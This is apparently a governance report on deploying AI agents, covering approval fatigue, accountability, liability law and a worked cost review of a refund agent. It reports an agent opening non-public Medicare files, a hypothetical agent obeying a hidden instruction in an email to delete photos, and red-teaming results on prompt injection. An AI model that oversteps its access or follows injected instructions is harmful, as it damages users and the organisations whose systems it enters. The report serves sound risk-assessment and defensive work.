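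| Result | Approves every action | Model filters first | Writes own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of excessive requests approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time per person, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model flagged all seven excessive actions, but people approved nearly half of the resulting approval requests. Blocking the actions would have stopped them all. A team that adds an automated check therefore has to decide whether the check should block an action or refer it to a person for approval.

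The third group did worst, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they saw. They felt no less in control than the other groups. The study lasted about 11 minutes, participants risked no real money, and Yan added later participants only to the third group. The difference between the third and first groups is fairly convincing, but the difference between the third and second could be due to chance.

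Yan's participants probably did better than Anthropic's testers because more than a third of the requests they reviewed were excessive, and each came with a plain description of the data, recipient or amount. The testers reviewed computer commands, only one of which was dangerous. Most real approvers are closer to the testers' position, since bad requests are rare when an agent works well.

Some errors give no visible sign that anything is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced defective code. Participants readily noticed defects that made a test fail, but they often missed defects in code that passed the tests, and remained highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect. An approver may therefore spend time on a request, feel diligent and still learn nothing about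 whether it is safe.

Oversight does help in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which 22 people used websites designed to trick them, for example with a pre-ticked box. They worked alone on half the tasks and watched a recording of an agent called Operator on the rest. They avoided the trick more often with the agent in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. When watching the agent, they usually succeeded by stopping it when it did something unexpected, but they paid less attention to anything outside its path. Since Operator avoided many of the tricks by itself, the comparison doesn't show how much the people's oversight helped.

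### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated results and discount information that contradicts them, which is called automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of this bias. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

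Past success makes the bias worse, because each good result makes the next check seem less worthwhile. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In Salerno, Gao and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the actual ones are probably worse.

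Even experts can rely too much on a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised 46 physicians' accuracy on medical questions from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model gave a wrong answer with a citation that seemed to support it, the physicians resisted it only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without such support. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, and those who already believed the answer may have judged generously. An approver who reads an agent's well-argued reasons for a payment faces a similar risk.

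### When approval counts

Reviewers should count human approval as a safeguard only if the approver receives few requests, has enough information and time to judge them, and has the authority to refuse.

**The agent should make few approval requests.** The steep fall in the testers' catch rate is the best reason for this condition. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. The team should require approval only for actions that are serious and fairly rare. Fewer requests aren't enough, though. In Yan's study, people who wrote their own rules received fewer requests than people who had to approve every action, but they still blocked less.

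An approval request should state what the action will do, because a short command can run a long program that the user can't see. In 31 of the file-handling reports, users couldn't tell from the request what they were approving. Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands in plain language and mentions their side effects. For a payment, the recipient and amount should come straight from the payment system, since an agent that has misunderstood the task will describe the wrong payment as confidently as the right one.

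**Time.** The team can calculate this before launch:

hours needed per day = requests per day × minutes per proper check ÷ 60

If an agent sends 200 approval requests a day and each takes three minutes to check properly, one person would need ten hours a day to check them. The team then has to hire more people, move some actions to another tier or acknowledge that the requests won't be checked properly. The team should also specify what happens when the approver is away. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default.

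**Authority to refuse.** Reviewers can't freely refuse an agent's action if refusing means missing a target for cases closed. Refusing should also take no more effort than approving, given how people in the labelling experiment behaved when corrections took longer. Salerno and colleagues add that reviewers need a way to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise the agent may soon propose a different command that does the same thing. Reviewers also need the relevant knowledge, because someone who can't read code can't usefully approve it.

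The format of a request also affects how well users can judge it. Anthropic found that users rejected 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of its plans. Plans may contain more mistakes or more matters of taste, but it's also easier to judge whether a plan makes sense than to judge its fortieth command in isolation. Approving a plan doesn't make every later step safe, so the hard limits have to stay in place.

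### Monitoring the approvers

An approval step that works at launch may stop working after six months without problems. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Very few rejections or very fast responses may mean that people have stopped reading the requests before approving them.

Approval rates and response times don't prove that a reviewer is catching bad requests. Suppose two clerks each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad, and each approves 97%. The first clerk refuses exactly the 30 bad requests, while the second refuses 30 good ones and approves all the bad ones. Their response times might also be the same.

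The team can tell them apart by planting bad requests and counting how many each clerk catches. Approving a planted request must have no real effect, as in Anthropic's experiment, where the vendor changed only the text on the screen. A clerk who catches 60% in the long run could easily catch anywhere from three to nine out of ten planted requests, so the team should combine several months of results before judging anyone. If the catch rate is poor, the most likely remedy is to send clerks fewer, clearer requests.

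### When the limits remove the agent's advantage

Limiting an agent can remove the benefit that justified it. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study complained that constant requests defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Stronger safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

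Some limits, such as removing a tool the task never needed, barely reduce the agent's usefulness. Others, such as isolating the agent, let it do more because the team can stop requiring approval for every step. Clinton says an internal agent at Anthropic writes more than half of the code changes submitted there. He attributes the company's ability to run it safely mainly to temporary machines with no access to live systems and to human review before any change takes effect.

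If the limits are heavy, the team should compare the agent with a fixed workflow again. Suppose staff spend six minutes on each of 100 scheduling conflicts a week. An unrestricted agent would save all 600 minutes. The restricted agent resolves 60 conflicts alone, needs four minutes of checking on each of another 30 and returns ten to staff, so it saves 420 minutes. A workflow that moves internal meetings to the next free slot resolves 55 and saves 330 minutes. The limits reduce the agent's saving by only 30%, but they reduce its lead over the workflow by two thirds, from 270 minutes to 90.

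The team should hold the restricted agent to the threshold it set in advance. If 90 minutes a week falls short of that threshold, the team should build the workflow instead, even though the agent would still save more time. The calendar agent may lose even that advantage, because under the tiers above it can't read event titles or write its own messages. That leaves it little to work with except free times and guest lists, which ordinary code can use just as well.

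## Settling who is accountable before launch

Shavit and colleagues name four parties that could have stopped their imaginary assistant from buying a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, and the company that built the assistant could have blocked purchases without approval. The user could have declined to let software with known faults spend money. The airline could have asked a person to confirm the sale. Each can blame the others, and the blame may fall on someone who couldn't reasonably have prevented the purchase.

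In their view, accountability should give people a reason to prevent harm as efficiently as possible. In the plane ticket example, the company that built the assistant should probably be accountable, because it can add one confirmation step for every user. The answer depends on the setting. More responsibility may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, and more on the company when it sells a similar agent to the public.

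The same problem arises inside a single organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class fare from the wrong city. The contractor's request was vague, the chatbot's developers let it pass on an incomplete request, and the booking agent's developers let it guess. The finance department could also have capped the fare.

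### What must exist before launch

The team can settle most of this before launch. The table applies six requirements to the booking agent. The requirements combine advice from several sources, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Requirement | For the booking agent | How to check it before launch |
|---|---|---|
| An accountable owner who can stop the feature | The head of travel, with a named deputy | Ask the owner to stop the agent during a test |
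| Someone with the authority to accept the residual risk | The finance director, if the possible loss exceeds what the head of travel may approve | Compare the worst case with that person's spending limit |
| An identity for the agent | Its own account with the airline and hotel systems | Ask an administrator to list what the account can do, then revoke it |
| Logs that separate the agent's actions from the user's | Each booking shows who or what made it, and for whom | Give an outsider one test booking and ask how it came about |
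| A route for complaints and redress | An address open to travellers and hotels, answered by someone who can pay or rebook | Send a complaint and time the reply |
| A plan for telling people who have been harmed | A named manager contacts any traveller whose passport details leak | Rehearse it with an invented leak |

One person should be accountable for the feature. Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, advised companies in May 2026 to assign a clear internal owner so that product, engineering, compliance and vendor teams don't each assume another team is responsible.

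The owner can't always accept the risk alone. Clinton writes that people who accept a risk must have the authority to do so. If the booking agent could spend $200,000 over a weekend but the head of travel may approve only $20,000, the team has to lower the agent's spending cap or ask the finance director to accept the risk as well. Having a second person accept the risk is also useful if the owner's bonus depends on launching the feature.

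Any member of staff on call should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, but only the owner should be able to restart it. If a clerk stops the booking agent needlessly, employees wait a few hours for their tickets, whereas if the clerk has to find a director first, the agent keeps buying tickets in the meantime. This rule would be wrong for an agent that people rely on in an emergency, because stopping it could do more harm than letting it run.

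The team also has to plan for an agent that stops partway through a task. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is turned off after sending two of five meeting invitations. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that warns the two guests already invited. If the booking agent stops after buying a flight but before booking a hotel room, the script should send the unfinished trip to a clerk. Any other agents it has started must stop too.

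**Complaints and redress.** The complaints address has to be open to people who never chose to use the agent, such as staff at a hotel that receives 40 bookings and 40 cancellations in one night. One challenge Shavit and colleagues list is how outsiders can alert a user whose agent is causing harm. Whoever answers complaints needs the power to put things right, so a chatbot that can only apologise is not enough.

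### Choosing the agent's identity

The account an agent uses to act in other systems largely determines whether anyone can tell afterwards who was responsible for its actions. Clinton describes a range of options in which responsibility is clear at either end but ambiguous in the middle.

| Account | Example | Who answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service account with a single purpose | The booking agent has its own login, which can only book travel | The agent's owner | Employees may use it to reach information they can't open themselves |
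| The user's own login, with the user present | An employee watches the agent fill in a booking form | The employee | The employee may not notice a mistake |
| The user's delegated access, with nobody watching | Overnight, the agent rebooks a cancelled flight and charges the employee's expense account | Unclear | The records may show only the employee's name |

Clinton's examples of the first type include an agent that sorts support tickets and the incident-response agent that his team reviewed. Each does one job for the business and has no human identity attached. The risk is that the agent's account can do more than the person instructing it. If the booking account can read every itinerary, a junior employee could ask the agent where the chief executive is staying. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. The booking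 system therefore has to check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

When employees run an agent under their own logins, Clinton holds them accountable for its actions, as for anything else they do with those credentials. This rule is clear but can be unfair. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught few dangerous commands, so an employee could be blamed for a mistake that almost anyone would have missed. The rule also benefits vendors, and Anthropic sells an agent that works this way. Reviewers should accept the rule only for actions that the employee can see and has time to judge.

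The third type is a problem because the employee gave the agent access but neither chose nor saw the action. The head of travel may say the agent was working for the employee, while the employee says the company supplied it. A team can usually avoid this dispute by moving the work to one end of the range. The booking agent could rebook flights under its own account, with the head of travel accountable for it, or it could wait until the employee wakes up.

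If the agent has to use delegated access, the company can reduce the ambiguity by following IMDA's recommendations. It should record whether the agent is acting independently or for a named user, make the access expire after a set time or session, and prevent the agent from passing it on. The team still has to name someone who is accountable for what happens while the user is away.

IMDA also recommends giving each agent a unique identity in a central register, tied to a supervising agent, a user or a department. The reviewers should follow that link until they reach a named person. An agent can't answer for harm, and in a department of 40 people everyone can assume a colleague is watching. Existing login systems make this harder because most are designed for one person per account. They work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates other agents.

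Shavit and colleagues suggest an identifier for dealings between organisations, similar to a business registration, that would show who is behind an agent. An airline could ask for it before selling an expensive ticket. They would keep it optional in many circumstances to protect privacy, and expect criminals to try to forge it.

### Records that show who did what

A separate identity for the agent helps only if the logs record it. Clinton requires that security staff be able to tell an agent's actions from a user's in the system where they already investigate incidents. For Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, that system can receive a separate feed with the user's identity and the name of each tool used, the settings, the result and the duration. As of July 2026, however, this activity didn't appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs, so a customer that never set up the feed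 could lack the records it needs.

When several agents share a task, a list of their actions may not be enough to settle who is accountable. If the company logs only the final purchase, the contractor in the Sydney example appears to have ordered a business-class ticket. Reid and colleagues recommend recording what each agent received and what it inferred. The log would show that the departure airport was missing and that the booking agent assumed head office.

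They also propose preventing the mistake with a structured form. If the form's departure airport field is empty, the booking agent has to ask. The form helps with accountability too, because it shows which side left the field blank.

### Dividing the work at PwC Singapore

IMDA's framework includes a case study of PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm whose staff use three agents, working mainly in sequence, to research and draft sections of internal reports. The firm divides responsibility among four groups, and the last column shows one way the booking agent's company could do the same.

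| Role at PwC Singapore | What it does | Equivalent for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use case owner | Confirms that the use is appropriate, makes sure people oversee it, and remains accountable for responsible use | The head of travel |
| Technology risk management team | Helps to assess risks and advises on controls, access rights and data sources | Security and privacy staff |
| AI Factory, the development team | Designs, builds and monitors the system, and manages changes of model | The engineers who run the agent |
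| End users and subject specialists | Check, correct and approve each draft before anyone relies on it | Travellers, who check the itinerary |

The division works well in one respect, because the risk team advises the owner and the owner can't hand accountability over to it. PwC also makes its developers, rather than users, responsible for watching for model changes. This matters because Anthropic's incident-response agent behaved differently when only its model changed.

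The owner, though, relies on the development team to tell them when something has gone wrong. The case study doesn't specify how quickly the developers must report a problem or who can switch the system off. Those gaps matter less for PwC, since its agents only write drafts. A company that used the same four roles for an agent that spends money would need to settle both points.

The last row is also weaker for the booking agent than for PwC. A specialist can correct a draft before using it, but a traveller may see the itinerary only after the agent has paid. The company would need to show the traveller the itinerary before the purchase or assign someone else to check it.

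### Vendors and contracts

Many companies buy their agents. When a vendor runs the agent or its model, Reid and colleagues describe the customer and the vendor as "jointly deploying one agent". IMDA holds that the organisation deploying an agent remains accountable for what it does, whatever the vendor promised. The customer therefore has to be able to control an agent it may not be able to inspect.

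A contract for the booking agent should answer at least these questions:

1. Will the vendor give notice before it changes the model or the tools?
2. Which actions does the vendor log, how long does it keep the logs, and how soon can the customer get them?
3. Who can stop the agent, and how quickly can the vendor revoke its access?
4. How soon must the vendor report an incident?
5. Who pays for a wrong booking, and up to what amount?

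IMDA also tells organisations to look for protections on security, performance and data. If the vendor won't provide them, the organisation should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk. It could build the agent itself or give the vendor's agent less to do. The drug company MSD, for example, confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own products by default, since vendors may not have tested how their agents behave elsewhere.

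A contract divides the cost of a failure between the company and the vendor, but the company still has to pay a traveller stranded at the airport first and recover the money from the vendor later. If the vendor's liability is capped at a month's fees, the company should count any loss above the cap as its own residual risk.

Contracts also leave out parties the company has never dealt with. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it governs every agent in a system when some of its customers are using their own. If a hotel's agent and the booking agent keep changing the same reservation, each may be working as its owner intended. The booking agent's owner can then only limit what the agent accepts from unknown parties and stop it when an exchange goes on too long.

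### When to name the owner

IMDA assigns responsibility after the company approves deployment, but it expects senior leaders to have already set the permitted uses and data limits. Mondaq calls for an owner and a written account of the agent's authority before deployment, but doesn't require either before building starts.

The main reason to name an owner earlier is that the design is still easy to change. If the head of travel knows in January that she will answer for the booking agent, she has a reason to ask for a spending cap before anyone writes the payment code. Naming her early also makes it less likely that a risk will go unowned, since developers often regard risks as another team's job.

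There are good reasons to wait, though. Nobody knows the agent's error rate in January, so the head of travel would be accepting a risk she can't yet judge. Many proposals never reach launch, and requiring a signed form for every idea may push employees into building agents without telling anyone. Also, if the head of travel changes jobs in April, the form will still carry her name, and her successor may never have read it.

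A team can deal with most of these objections by naming the owner before building and leaving the decision to accept the risk until later. The owner has the power to set limits or end the project from the start. Before launch, once there are test results, the owner decides whether to accept the residual risk. If the owner leaves, the successor has to accept that risk or stop the agent. Prototypes that can't reach real data, money or people don't need this process.

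Larger companies can adjust the procedure to the risk. MSD sorts agents into five levels according to factors such as their permissions and human oversight. The lowest levels get a light procedure, the middle ones need an impact assessment, and the highest go to a review of the company's technical architecture. No study has compared projects that named an owner early with projects that waited, so when to name one remains a judgement.

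### What the law settles

Naming an owner inside the company doesn't determine who is liable in court. As of early October 2026, legislators and a Canadian tribunal had answered parts of that question, but each answer is narrow. A team should get legal advice for the countries where its agent will operate.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the system autonomously caused the harm. The legislature adopted it on 9 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Civil Code to address Artificial Intelligence defences in civil actions*, and the governor approved it on 13 October. The legislature's analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), calls the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had yet tested the defence. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would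 probably have rejected the defence anyway.

The analysis gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without properly testing how it handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. To win a negligence claim, the pedestrian has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. The company can't defend itself by saying that the software made its own decision, but it can argue that the carmaker was partly at fault for leaving out a manual override.

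TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability, or liability without fault. The final text addresses much of that objection, since defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. These two arguments can sound much alike, so courts will find it difficult to distinguish them.

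The review itself could become evidence, because a company would struggle to call an action unforeseeable if its own reviewers had listed it six months earlier. Not writing the list for that reason would be unwise, because a court can still ask what a careful company would have foreseen, and the team would lose its best means of preventing the harm.

The European Union's new rules on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover software, including AI. They apply to products that a company places on the market or puts into service from 9 December 2026. Some summaries, including one by Product Law Perspective (2026), still use the original wording, "after December 9", but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) moved the start date a day earlier. A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so building an agent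 in-house doesn't exempt it from the rules.

The directive covers only these harms to individuals: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. A traveller whose agent bought the wrong ticket couldn't use the directive to recover the price, because that loss is purely financial, but she might have a claim if the agent deleted her holiday photographs.

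Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if a claimant presents a plausible case. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. The company can rebut either presumption, but that will be hard without logs of what the agent did.

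The company also can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party contributed to the harm. Suppose an outsider hides an instruction in a hotel's confirmation email, and the agent follows it and deletes the photographs. If the agent was defective, the company is liable for the full loss. It can't limit its liability to the injured person by contract. It can seek repayment from another liable company, but it may have waived that right against a small software supplier.

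A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product went on sale, unless the defect came from an update within its control or from the lack of a needed safety update. A large enough modification can also bring an older product under the new rules. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and must create or increase a hazard. A team that expects to move its agent to a newer model therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to consider that change in its first review.

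The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and lawmakers have postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. An agent that books travel is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably is. The postponement doesn't cover the Act's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

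People often cite the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) to show that companies are accountable for their AI. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

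In the best-known passage, the tribunal called "remarkable", and rejected, the submission that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The passage, which the law firm Lerners quotes in full, begins with "in effect", so this wording is the tribunal's summary of the airline's position.

The Moffatt decision is well known but narrow. Moffatt won because he had relied on a false statement and lost money as a result. An agent that cancels a booking may cause the same loss without telling the customer anything, so the customer would need a different kind of claim. A tribunal for small disputes decided the case, and other courts don't have to follow it. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools.

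The table applies these rules to a travel company whose agents deal with the public.

| What the agent does | Most relevant rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a customer the wrong refund policy, and the customer relies on it | *Moffatt*, in British Columbia | Whether the company took reasonable care |
| Cancels a customer's hotel room by mistake | Ordinary contract or negligence law, and in California the ban on blaming the AI's autonomy | Whether the company broke its contract or was careless |
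| Deletes a customer's holiday photographs | The EU directive, for products first sold or used after 8 December 2026 | Whether the agent was defective |
| Ranks people who apply for jobs | The AI Act's high-risk duties, from December 2027 | What other employment and data laws already require |

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia's government on 10 September. That was at least 72 days after the agent opened the files and at least ten days after OpenAI found out.

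The two delays have different remedies. To shorten the first, a company needs logs that record when an agent enters a system it wasn't meant to, and someone who sees the alert.

Better logs wouldn't have shortened the second delay, because OpenAI already knew about the access. A company can have a reason to wait, such as finding out which files the agent opened and whether they identify anyone, but the organisation that holds the files can often answer those questions faster. That organisation may also need to close the gap that let the agent in or warn the people affected, and it can't start until someone tells it.

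A launch plan can therefore set two deadlines, one for noticing that the agent has accessed a system it shouldn't have and one for first notifying that system's owner. For the booking agent, each might be a day. The company can keep the first notice short and admit what it doesn't yet know. The plan should name the person who sends the notice, and they shouldn't have to wait for the company to agree on who was to blame.

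## A worked review of a customer refund agent

The online shop from the earlier examples receives 10,000 refund requests a month, and its product team wants an agent to handle them. The shop and all its figures are fictional, and only results attributed to a named source are real.

Staff handle every request today. Each one takes a clerk about ten minutes and costs $5, so the shop spends $50,000 a month. The team compares three designs:

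- **A, a fixed workflow.** The customer fills in a form, and a model sorts the complaint into a category. Code pays up to $100 if the courier's or the warehouse's records support the claim, and sends every other request to a clerk. This design resolves 60% of requests.
- **B, an agent with a low limit.** The model decides which records to check and whether the claim is valid. It can pay up to $100 alone, but a clerk has to approve anything larger. It resolves 75%.
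- **C, an agent with a high limit.** The same agent can pay up to $500 without asking anyone. It resolves 80%.

### The cost of an ordinary month

The team adds up four items for each design:

monthly cost = staff handling + running cost + approvals + wrongful refunds

| | A: workflow | B: agent, approval above $100 | C: agent, free up to $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved | 6,000 | 7,500 | 8,000 |
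| Staff handling of the rest | $20,000 | $12,500 | $10,000 |
| Running cost | $500 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Approvals | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Wrongful refunds | $1,200 | $3,000 | $7,200 |
| Monthly total | $21,700 | $19,500 | $20,200 |

The workflow wrongly pays 0.5% of the requests it resolves, or 30 refunds averaging $40. For B, the team assumes an error rate of 1% and the same average refund. For C, it assumes an error rate of 1.5% and an average of $60, because nobody checks the larger payments. B's approvals cost $1,000 because a clerk spends about four minutes on each of 500 large refunds.

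C resolves the most requests but costs more than B. It saves $2,500 in staff handling and $1,000 in approvals, but loses an extra $4,200 to wrongful refunds.

All three designs cut the current $50,000 cost by more than half, so a team that compared its agent only with current costs would approve any of them. B costs $2,200 a month less than the workflow, a saving of 10.1%.

B's 1% rate of wrongful refunds needs checking, because an agent's errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

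chance that all n steps succeed = pⁿ

A disputed refund could take 20 steps, such as finding the order, checking the courier's record and comparing dates. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole request succeeds only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). About 18 requests in 100 would then contain a mistake, but the team has assumed that only one resolved request in 100 ends in a wrongful refund. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the mistakes are harmless, corrected by the agent or passed to a clerk. Otherwise each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

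The team can raise the success rate by giving the model fewer steps. If code does the lookups and leaves five steps to the model, the same 99% success rate per step gives a 95% success rate for the whole task.

Published tests suggest that 1% is ambitious. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a 2024 test by Ruan and colleagues in which even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time without being attacked. That rate doesn't predict B's, because the models tested are now old and Ruan and colleagues were looking for risky behaviour. The shop still has to demonstrate its 1% before relying on it.

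### Pricing an attack

A customer might also deliberately get the agent to pay a refund it shouldn't. Zhang (2025) warns in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* that a small share of users can talk customer-service agents into concessions that policy forbids, and that other people bear the cost.

The team imagines that a customer finds wording that gets any claim paid and posts it on a forum on a Friday evening. By Monday, 300 customers have used it, and each has collected the most that the agent can pay alone. The team guesses that the chance of this is 2% a month. To compare that risk with ordinary costs, it uses:

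expected loss = probability × loss if it happens

For B this is 0.02 × 300 × $100, or $600 a month. For C it is 0.02 × 300 × $500, or $3,000 a month. IMDA describes risk as a function of likelihood and impact. Multiplying the two is reasonable here because both are real quantities, unlike the scores in a risk priority number.

In this attack, a hidden instruction could make the workflow's model pick the wrong category, but the shop would lose nothing because code still pays only if the records support the claim. The shop would give up this protection if it let the model judge from a photo whether goods were damaged. Modern Retail reports in *brands are battling a surge of AI-driven return fraud* that a customer of Boll & Branch, which sells bed linen, sent what appeared to be AI-generated photos of torn sheets. The company asked the customer to show the damage on a video call and got no reply.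 Under design A, a clerk would handle such a claim.

With the attack included, the monthly totals are $21,700 for A, $20,100 for B and $23,200 for C. C now costs more than the workflow. B still costs less, but only by $1,600, or 7.4%.

The $600 expected loss is an average. In most months the shop would lose nothing to this attack, but in a bad month it would lose $30,000 with B. The chance of at least one bad month in a year is about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²), and one such month would wipe out almost 14 months of B's ordinary saving over the workflow. With C, the shop would lose $150,000 in a bad month, more than eight years' saving. A large retailer can absorb a loss like that and stay in business long enough for its losses to average out. A small shop might go bankrupt first, so it should rule out C regardless of the average.

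The team can also work out how likely an attack would have to be before the agent lost its lead:

break-even probability = monthly saving without attacks ÷ loss from one attack

For B this is $2,200 ÷ $30,000, or about 7.3% a month. For C it is only 1%.

According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers on one benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. That 2.0% isn't comparable to the shop's 2% a month, which also depends on how many people try. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and attempts are independent, ten attempts a month give the shop's 2%, and 38 attempts, fewer than one request in 250, give 7.3%. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, so with that model one customer making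 15 attempts could be enough to exceed 7.3%. The benchmark doesn't test refunds, and a real shop's rate could be higher or lower.

### What a clean test proves

Before B pays anyone, the shop can test it in proposal-only form on past requests. Suppose that it handles 300 requests without recommending a single wrongful refund. The true rate could still be above zero, and a statistical rule gives a rough upper limit:

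upper limit at 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were claiming operations with no deaths or complications, for use with more than 30 cases. The rule follows from the formula for successive steps. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 independent trials with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop's result of no failures is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 1%.

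On 7,500 resolved requests, 1% is 75 wrongful refunds, or $3,000 a month. The team assumed this figure for B, so the test supports the assumption but doesn't show that B does any better. To show that B matches the workflow's 0.5%, the team would need about 600 trials with no failures. If one of the 300 trials fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

The cost table should use the team's best estimate of each design's failure rate, not the upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using upper limits to be cautious can backfire in later decisions. Suppose the workflow passes all 3,000 of its trials and the agent passes all 300 of its trials. Their upper limits are 0.1% and 1%, but the difference comes entirely from the amount of testing. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that comparing options by their upper limits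 can produce incoherent results. Once the team has reached a verdict using its best estimates, it should check whether the verdict still holds at the upper limits.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Test cases often aren't independent, because people write a few and then vary the wording. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this:

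effective trials = trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of versions of each case, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the shop's 300 requests are 30 cases in ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1, they count as only about 158 independent trials. The upper limit is then closer to 2% than 1%. Kaur calls this an approximation, but any similarity between the results makes a clean result weaker evidence.

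Trials are representative if they resemble the conditions in which the agent will be used. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The coding result was correct for that environment but did not help predict the success rate in the graphical interface.

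The shop has the same problem if it tests only on old emails, because customers wrote those to a clerk. The sample should also cover a whole year, since claims for unwanted Christmas presents differ from claims for items bought in summer sales.

### Why attackers break these assumptions

Honest customers send the claims they have, but an attacker chooses a claim and revises each message based on the agent's last reply. The attacker's attempts therefore depend on one another and concentrate on the agent's weak points.

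*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that attacks designed for the model under test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. In a separate comparison, repeating each of five attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

That model dates from 2024, and newer ones resist attacks better. But NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. An attacker could therefore develop a message on another company's agent and send the shop only the finished version.

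Attackers also repeat whatever works. If one wording in 1,000 defeats the agent, a test of 300 random wordings will probably miss it. Once somebody posts that wording online, hundreds of customers may send it in the same weekend. The failure rate among those requests could be close to 100%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

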